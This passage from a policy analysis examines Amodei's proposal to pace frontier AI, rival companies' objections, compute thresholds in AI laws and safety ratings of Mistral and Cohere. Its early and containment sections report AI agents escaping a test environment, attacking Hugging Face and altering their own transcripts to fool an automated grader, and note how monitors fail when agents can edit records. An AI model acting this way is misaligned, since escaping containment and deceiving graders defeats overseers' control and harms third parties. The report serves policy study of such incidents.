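In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, one of Amodei's (2026) two reasons for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement).

The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents through hacking exercises. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the proposal by the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents escaped their isolated environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they tried to compromise the system grading them. Amodei conceded that the damage was minimal, but he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

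Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator.

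Pacing in this sense would let training continue, but companies would take the time they need to make a model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argued that with current models to study, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

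Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their agreement may be shallow. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's development.

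### Gomez on who writes the rules

Cohere published Gomez's answer, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, on 13 September. He begins by conceding that AI needs guardrails, which he thinks nobody disputes. Cohere's systems run in banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, where a failure can spread far beyond one user, and he writes that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. In his view, the dispute is over who writes the guardrails, who takes part and whose interests they protect.

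Gomez also argues that, under the proposal, a handful of dominant Silicon Valley companies would set safety standards for the whole world and decide how fast the technology advances. He says they are asking for competition rules to be bent so that they can do this, and are using fear to get their way. He considers "cartel" the accurate word. His co-founder Nick Frosst endorsed the phrase "state-sanctioned cartel", according to BetaKit's *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez says Canada could become a data centre superpower*.

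A cartel is an agreement among competitors to restrict output, fix prices or divide a market. An agreement among AI developers to limit the pace of development comes close to that. Holland & Knight warn that opponents could characterise it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, which would raise serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. Existing protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements. Companies also lack official guidance. The American authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

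Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as wanting the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". This is vaguer than a request for an exemption, though Gomez was not the only one to interpret it as one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's case for an exemption a ruse, but they still want structured talks on safety.

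The word "cartel" also conflates slowing down with setting rules. If the leading laboratories slowed only themselves, companies outside the pact would gain. Suppose the leaders are 10 points ahead of a smaller company on some test and improve by 10 points a year, while the smaller company improves by 14. The smaller company catches up in two and a half years. If the leaders agree to improve by only 5 points a year, it catches up in about thirteen months. A company in Mistral's position should welcome such a pact, but a power to decide which models count as safe and who may certify them could hurt it.

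Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) warns that a constraint Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes a competitive advantage once the state imposes it on rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between principled and self-interested supporters of a regulation "bootleggers and Baptists", after bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. Il Foglio complains that Anthropic acts as both.

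How much this matters depends on the cost. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If the figure is right, Anthropic is paying an average of $200 million a year, more than four-fifths of the recurring revenue Cohere reported for 2025. But a smaller company would need a smaller team, and Amodei's demand covers frontier companies, and Cohere is not one. The cost would keep competitors out only if governments imposed the duty on companies well below the frontier.

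The pact may also never form. Hoffman (2026) points out in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta trains its own models, does not want to join one.

### Rating agencies and car dealers

Gomez supports the charge with two historical examples. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules. It gave official status to three rating agencies and published no criteria for others to earn it. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three such agencies, and they went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

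The regulator recognised several more rating agencies in the 1980s and 1990s, but mergers brought the number back to three. Congress passed a law in 2006 to increase competition. Even so, when the Federal Reserve set up emergency lending to companies during the pandemic, it at first accepted ratings only from the established agencies, as Open Banker recounts. This supports Gomez's case because it suggests that a market open to new entrants can stay closed in practice if public bodies keep relying on the same few firms.

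The analogy fits some evaluators much better than others. A rating agency that displeased a client risked losing the fee to a competitor. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies, so it doesn't face that pressure. But David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, says that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and The American Conservative alleges that part of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Such ties, if real, are a reason to want several evaluators with different backers. Still, a donor with friends at a company has less influence over an evaluator than a paying client does. Accenture, if it does have a billion-dollar contract with Anthropic, is close to what Gomez describes.

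Amodei prefers a comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank supervisor acts for the state and can order changes, while an evaluator from METR could only report what it found, unless a law gave it more power. Supervisors also worked inside the largest American banks before 2008 and did not prevent the financial crisis.

Gomez's other example is the European car market. In 1985 manufacturers lobbied for a broad exemption from competition law, arguing that they had to control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex, safety-critical machines. The exemption let them restrict sales and servicing to approved dealers. The European Commission later loosened these restrictions, partly to give independent garages access to technical information. The example is a fair warning about companies that pick their own evaluators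 and shut others out in the name of safety, but it fits poorly in other ways. The car exemption covered contracts between a manufacturer and its dealers, while a pacing agreement would bind direct competitors. Competition law usually treats agreements between competitors more severely, so the example is milder than Gomez's accusation. The approved dealers also had no role in checking on the manufacturer, whereas evaluators are meant to check on AI developers.

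### The alternative to a pact

The subtitle of Gomez's essay calls for "evidenced standards" in place of a cartel. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he told an investment summit in Toronto on 15 September that solutions would come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and that countries must coordinate in confronting the risks. In June he said that leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit largely agreed that democracies should coordinate on standards (Fortune, 2026). When Cohere joined voluntary commitments on responsible AI at the White House in 2023, Gomez told Axios (2023) that AI for businesses needed different rules from AI for consumers.

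This is closer to Amodei's position than the word "cartel" suggests. Both men want common standards, a role for government and cooperation among democracies. They differ on whether companies should agree on a pace and on who drafts the rules. Amodei can answer the second point with his September essay, which, as The American Conservative quotes it, already called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

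If a legislature sets the speed limit, competitors don't have to agree on one, which answers most of the cartel charge. Gomez could still object that a company with a stake in the law wrote the first draft. He could also object that an American law would set the pace for countries that had no vote on it, a serious concern for a Canadian company with German partners.

Gomez's praise for Trump's opposition to self-regulation is harder to reconcile with the alternative Gomez proposes. Trump had also rejected the slowdown, and opposing self-regulation leads to public rules only if a government then writes them.

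### Mensch on negligence

In a CNBC interview on 29 September, Mensch said that the American debate had been a cover for "the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a new model that fell short of its safety standards. Mensch argued that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, so companies need systems to contain them. He said Mistral provides its business customers with monitoring for their agents. The company has no plans to slow the development of its own advanced models.

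Some evidence supports the charge. OpenAI deliberately disabled its usual safeguards for the July test, and the agents escaped through a configuration error, according to Il Foglio. Anthropic described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into real organisations' systems. These look like ordinary security failures, and a slower timetable would not by itself have fixed a faulty configuration.

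If companies do hide carelessness behind talk of future dangers, as Mensch argues, outside evaluators with desks and badges at those companies are well placed to notice it. His argument therefore weakens the case for limits on pace but strengthens the case for outside evaluators. Amodei does not claim that his own company is blameless. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the July incident had happened to it.

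Another remedy for negligence is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Townhall points out that Amodei's September essay leaves out product liability, and argues that liability would cost Anthropic more than audits because it grows with what a product does. Liability would also be easier on small companies than a fixed yearly bill. But courts award damages after the harm, which is too late for an attack that does more damage than any company could pay for.

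### Whether containment is enough

Containment acts when an agent tries to do something. Suppose customers' agents carry out a million tasks, the model attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and a monitor stops 99 percent of these attempts. Of the 100 harmful attempts, one succeeds. Better training could halve the number of attempts, or a better monitor could halve the share that succeeds, and either change would halve the expected harm. If nothing else mattered, a company could reasonably choose whichever was cheaper.

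The choice is harder when the same fault that makes a model misbehave also makes the monitor fail. In July the agents tried to trick their automated grader by changing the transcripts of their own activity. A monitor that reads records an agent can alter may stop far fewer than 99 percent of harmful attempts. If it stops only 50 percent, fifty attempts succeed in the example above instead of one. Engineers should put the records out of the agent's reach, but they then have to foresee every way a capable agent might find to reach them.

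About 95 percent of the agents in the July incident ran an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, so neither monitoring for business customers nor Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities from the public would have affected them. Stricter containment inside OpenAI might have stopped them, and a developer could apply Mensch's principle to its own tests. The laboratories answer that containment does not remove the cause. Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore wants evaluators to examine training too.

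Someone also has to put containment in place. Mistral can't do this for private copies of its open models, and BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* says Cohere does not control how customers use its models. Some users, such as a careful bank, may monitor their agents better than any distant supplier could, but criminals will not monitor theirs.

### How much danger the companies see

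Cohere's founders doubt the most extreme predictions about AI. Its CEO, Aidan Gomez, called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time", according to Mollman (2023) in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our time...’*. He challenged doomsday predictions again at a conference in September 2026, as Kervin (2026) reports in *AI companies need to show their work*. In a June 2026 interview for Newcomer Pod, *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk*, he also discussed why reliance on a handful of AI companies could become the industry's biggest risk.

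Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst gives the fullest reasons. He told a research conference in Toronto that language models will not destroy humanity and that AI is "not a god inside a computer", BetaKit reported. In Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026), he said that current technology would not lead to AGI anytime soon, because improving a language model mostly makes it better at what it already does well. In programming, for example, he said AI has automated the easy parts, yet companies, including Cohere, keep hiring engineers for the hard ones. He disagrees with his mentor Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who warns of grave danger, but mainly about timing, and he thinks the warnings are worth having.

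Even if Frosst is right about AGI, much of the risk remains. Breaking into a hospital's network takes skill at only one kind of task, and Frosst himself says language models keep improving at the tasks that suit them. Programming is one of these, and a company's models can become very good at finding security flaws while it still hires engineers. Gomez acknowledges this risk when he warns about cheap cyberattacks. Cohere is thus publicly sceptical about extinction but concerned about serious, more limited harm. In the CNBC interview, Mensch spoke of a more immediate problem, agents that do unexpected things with their tools.

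### Interests and arguments

The plan would affect the two companies differently. Mistral is raising money to train larger models, and Mensch expects the next one to narrow the gap with the frontier. The closer Mistral gets, the sooner a speed limit on frontier companies would apply to it. Cohere mostly builds smaller models, so it would hardly notice such a limit, but rules about which models a bank or ministry may use could affect it a lot. Mensch rejects a slowdown and Gomez contests who writes the rules, so each is most vocal about the part of the plan that could hurt his company most.

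The same suspicion applies to Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. He thinks someone other than Amodei should set the pace. Cohere gains from distrust of American suppliers. After the June cut-off of Anthropic's models, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, reported a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. Cohere is Canada's champion, and that same month Gomez was urging governments to "back champions".

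A speaker's financial interest does not refute their argument. Gomez's income has no bearing on whether an American regulator once protected three rating agencies from competition, which is a matter of record. Interest matters more when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months deserves less weight because it rests mostly on his word, and Il Foglio objects that he does not explain how he reached it. Mensch's assurance about Mistral's monitoring also deserves less weight until outsiders test the system. The evidence about the July incident is stronger, because METR investigated it and Hugging Face, the victim, published its own account alongside OpenAI's.

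Amodei answers the charge of self-interest with what he calls a race to the top. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Readers again have only his word for this, but he also describes a mechanism that others could observe. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but he says it works to some extent for companies that are behind. If so, Cohere could put some pressure on larger competitors by publishing its own test results, so that banks and ministries can ask those competitors for theirs.

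## The argument that duties should grow with scale

Security staff, outside evaluators and tests for dangerous capabilities cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If a basic programme cost $10 million a year, it would take about 4 percent of the recurring revenue Cohere reported for 2025, but 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. Identical duties would burden the smallest developers most and could drive some out of the market. Supporters of proportionate rules therefore want duties to rise with the scale of the model or the company.

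Fixed costs alone would justify a subsidy as easily as an exemption. The case for an exemption also depends on severe risk being concentrated in the most capable models, so that testing a weaker one adds little safety. EU law reflects roughly this assumption, tying systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for such models say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

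Regulators also need to know early which models are capable enough to worry about. Developers can test a model only after training it, and a careless tester can miss some of its capabilities. But developers can estimate training compute beforehand, so legislators in Europe, the United States and South Korea have all used it to decide which developers owe heavier duties.

### Where the laws draw the line

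The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and large language models pass that figure easily. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that all providers must document their models for authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including both Cohere and Mistral.

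The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, according to the copy of the guidelines published by PPC Land (2025). The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A provider may argue that its model is too weak to pose such risks, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for instance because of its abilities or its number of business users.

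California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from its internal use of models. These larger companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

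New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law after amendments that brought the two close together. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A model above it is covered only if it also uses the most advanced techniques and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and maintain a system for responding to accidents. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which would hardly deter a company able to train such a model.

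### Estimating the compute

Mistral has not published the training compute of Large 4, so outsiders have to estimate it, using six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token. The model has 49 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 6 × 49 × 10⁹ = 2.94 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At that rate, training would reach 10²⁵ FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ FLOP at about 340 trillion.

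Mistral does not say how much text it used to train Large 4. Stanford CRFM, a university group that scores AI companies on openness, quotes the company's policy in its *Mistral Transparency Report*: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Figures from other developers suggest what is plausible. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Training Large 4 would have taken 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with DeepSeek's amount, less than half the EU threshold, and 1.06 × 10²⁵ with Alibaba's, just over it. Reaching the American and Korean threshold would have required more than nine times Alibaba's amount.

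The formula mostly underestimates training compute. It covers a model's first pass over its training text, but developers now add a large phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from those that succeed. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If Mistral trained Large 4 on 30 trillion tokens of text, using 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and then on 5 trillion tokens of the model's own answers, the second phase would add about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total above 10²⁵. The formula also leaves out the extra compute needed to process very long texts and to generate artificial training data with other models.

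The hardware offers a second way to estimate training compute for Large 3, released in December 2025. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training, and a well-run project might use 40 percent of that. The 3,000 chips would then perform 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 96 days. A lower-precision format could halve that time. Even at that speed, reaching 10²⁶ would take more than a year. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) gives 41 billion active parameters, so training would reach the EU line of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 41 trillion tokens.

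A three-month training run is not unusual, so Large 3 could be on either side of the EU's line for systemic risk. Mistral AI's legal documentation page *Mistral Large 3.0* classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. This is only weak evidence that Mistral puts it below the line, because models with systemic risk are also general-purpose models.

Published estimates are scarce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimated that training Mistral's Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It inferred the figure partly from the model's test scores and from the hardware Mistral probably had. If Epoch is right, Mistral crossed the EU threshold two years before Large 4. It would still have time to bring Large 2 into compliance, because providers have until August 2027 for models released before August 2025.

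Cohere's Command A, from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. Its training compute would therefore pass 10²⁵ FLOP at 15 trillion tokens, less than half the number Large 4 would need, although Large 4 is about nine times as big. Cohere has not said how many tokens it trained the model on. The same later deadline applies to Command A.

Developers in Asia and the Middle East mostly seem to have used less compute. LG AI Research reported training the 32-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 4.0 on about 14 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These developers' later models may have used more, but South Korea's compute threshold is far above what its developers have reported.

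| Law | Line | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | General-purpose model offered in the EU | Above | Above |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Uncertain; Large 4 is close | Uncertain |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Very probably below | Very probably below |
| SB 53, heavier duties | Also revenue above $500 million | Below on compute; may pass on revenue from 2027 | Below on compute; revenue is getting closer |
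| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and further criteria | Very probably below | Very probably below |

The revenue entries involve some guesswork. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which for a growing company is lower than its annual recurring revenue in December. If Mistral's recurring revenue rose evenly from $300 million to $1 billion during 2026, it would earn about $650 million that year and pass the revenue test in 2027. Cohere, which had at most about $640 million in recurring revenue in September 2026, may need another year. The revenue test matters for either company only once it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

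### The Code of Practice

The AI Act describes its duties in general terms, and the EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how a provider can meet them. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the law. A company that doesn't sign must still comply and prove it by other means.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form on each model's design, training data, compute and energy use, and keeps it for ten years.

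The safety chapter requires much more. The provider must write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, specifies the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. Before releasing a model, it must identify and analyse the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. It must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it must also give independent evaluators free access to its most advanced model versions, including ones with few safety restrictions. It has as little as two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure.

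Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories of the code, among them OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. The European Commission's page listed 28 signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September, after eight small organisations had disappeared from the list and one had joined. Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha remained, but none of the Asian or Middle Eastern developers named in this report appeared on either list. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

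Signing the safety chapter commits a company to little unless it has a model with systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that Aleph Alpha planned not to sign that chapter because it had given up frontier models. The Commission lists Cohere as a signatory without any such reservation. But if none of Cohere's models has systemic risk, it has the same obligations as if it had signed only the chapters on transparency and copyright.

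Aleph Alpha, which contributed to the drafting, praised the code's proportionality in *A Signature and a Stance*. Small firms may get simplified ways to comply, exemptions from some reporting, and help with monitoring their models from the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. But these allowances are limited to companies no larger than what the EU calls a small mid-cap, which has fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in assets. Cohere has more than 800 employees. Mistral raised €3 billion in a single round and expects recurring revenue far above the turnover limit. Both are too large to qualify, though they are far smaller than OpenAI.

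A separate exemption lets open-source developers skip the documentation if they release a model under a free and open licence, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A licence that forbids commercial use, such as Cohere's for Command A, does not qualify. Open models above the systemic-risk threshold lose the exemption and carry the full set of duties. Customers could download Mistral's Large 4 by 29 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). A difference of a few trillion training tokens could put that model above or below the threshold, and so decide whether Mistral owes almost everything in the code or very little.

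This makes the threshold hard to enforce. Open models below it are exempt from the documentation that records a model's compute. The AI Office can still demand the figure, but it must first suspect that a model is over the threshold.

Parts of the safety chapter also fit open models badly. A provider can't monitor private copies, so the code allows it to follow code repositories and social media and collect reports from users instead. These methods would probably miss a careful attacker. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once they are public.

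### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order changes, and fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. For a company with revenue of $240 million, that limit is about $17 million, or 7 percent of revenue, while 3 percent would be about $7 million. The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of revenue for a company of Cohere's size than for OpenAI, although the AI Office can impose a smaller fine.

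Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the press had already reported the requests by then.) One set concerned safety, specifically protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about it. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

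The Commission did not say who received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said only that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, and that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not immediately answer when a reporter asked whether the Commission had contacted them. A request to Mistral would have been a useful clue about its status, especially if it contained the extra questions.

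The Commission has been more open about OpenAI and Anthropic. In early November it sent both companies further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, they were the first companies the Commission had named. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both.

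The Commission has announced no action against Mistral or Cohere. This is to be expected from an authority that starts with the most capable models and the worst known incidents, so it is weak evidence of whether the two companies comply. Either could also be among the unnamed recipients.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to look much further. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 staff in its safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter which warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about compute and test results. A company close to the compute threshold has the most to gain from a low estimate of its compute, so those checks matter more for Mistral than for OpenAI, whose models are well above the threshold.

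### How well compute tracks danger

The chairs themselves doubted that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would keep working. It covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years, most of them far from the frontier by then. They suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, adding capability tests, or announcing that enforcement would cover only risks specific to the frontier. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would probably exempt both Mistral and Cohere from the safety duties.

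A fixed compute threshold would also miss more of the dangerous models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 23 in three years, and a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 4.4 × 10²³. A fixed threshold thus covers more and more models that are ordinary by current standards, while models below it reach abilities that used to require exceeding it. Raising or lowering the threshold can fix only one of these problems at a time.

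Training compute also doesn't measure how much computation a model uses for each answer, which strongly affects Claude Opus 5.5's score. Nor does it show what a model is good at. The preview of Large 4, for example, scored high on one test of hacking skills. Large 4's general score would help Mistral rebut the presumption for that model, but Mistral would have to explain the hacking score.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still want one as a first filter. Testing every model thoroughly would cost too much, and a developer that wanted a low score on a capability test could run the test badly. Compute is harder to disguise, since large training runs need thousands of chips and leave billing records. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its provider can contest the presumption. Dangerous models below the threshold are a harder problem, and the EU's power to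 designate them is an advantage over a law that relies only on a compute threshold.

Designation also limits how far companies can avoid the threshold through design choices. Suppose Mistral planned to train a model like Large 4 on 35 trillion tokens and stopped at 33 trillion. The formula would give 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.03 × 10²⁵. The model would be barely weaker, but the presumption would no longer apply. Choices made for ordinary engineering reasons have larger effects. A trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters on every token would pass 10²⁵ FLOP at 1.7 trillion tokens, a twentieth of what Large 4 needs. Large 4 really does take less compute to train, but two models of similar ability can end up on opposite sides of the threshold because of their design.

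A company just below a threshold has far fewer duties than its model's abilities would suggest. The EU requires a copyright policy and a training summary for an open model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a safety framework, outside evaluators, risk assessments and incident reports for one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California's revenue test adds an intermediate step, but it measures a company's ability to pay. If a company with $100 million in revenue published the weights of a very dangerous model, California would require a transparency report and incident reports, but no safety framework.

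Adding more tiers would make the jump in duties smaller. A law could require a short standard set of cyber and biological tests for every model above, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, and reserve the full programme for models whose results raise concern. If the AI Office ran these tests itself, the public would bear the fixed cost instead of Cohere. Open models would have to be tested before their weights are released.

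## Whether their published safety practices are weaker

Mistral and Cohere publish much less about severe risks than the leading laboratories do. Mistral promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but two years later outside researchers had not found one. Cohere did publish a framework, but it sets no limits for the catastrophic risks that take up most of Anthropic's framework. No law clearly requires either company to publish a framework, so their published documents mostly reflect what each has chosen to disclose. Mid-sized developers vary, however, and one group of assessors rated the framework of G42, in the United Arab Emirates, above Google DeepMind's.

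### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and grouped it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies domain by domain, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). Not every expert graded every domain, and each could choose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

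Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral, which the institute graded for the first time, came last with 0.33. The table compares Mistral with Anthropic and the three Chinese companies in the index. Existential safety here means preparation for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Domain | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
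|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Mistral's letter grades differ from DeepSeek's only in current harms, a domain that depends heavily on how models behave in tests. Without that domain, I estimate from the published averages that DeepSeek would score about 0.4 points and Mistral between 0.26 and 0.40, so the two may be level on published practices alone. Z.ai would still be ahead of both, with about 0.7.

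Some experts must have given Mistral a passing grade in at least one of the five domains where it has an F. Five unanimous Fs and a D- would have produced an overall score below 0.17, about half of what Mistral received.

The institute's grading sheets for risk assessment are nearly empty for Mistral Large 3, the model it examined. The institute found no published tests of whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, deception or manipulation. It also found no account of how Mistral tries to bring out abilities that don't appear in ordinary use, no mention of outside testing before release, and no bounty for people who report dangerous behaviour.

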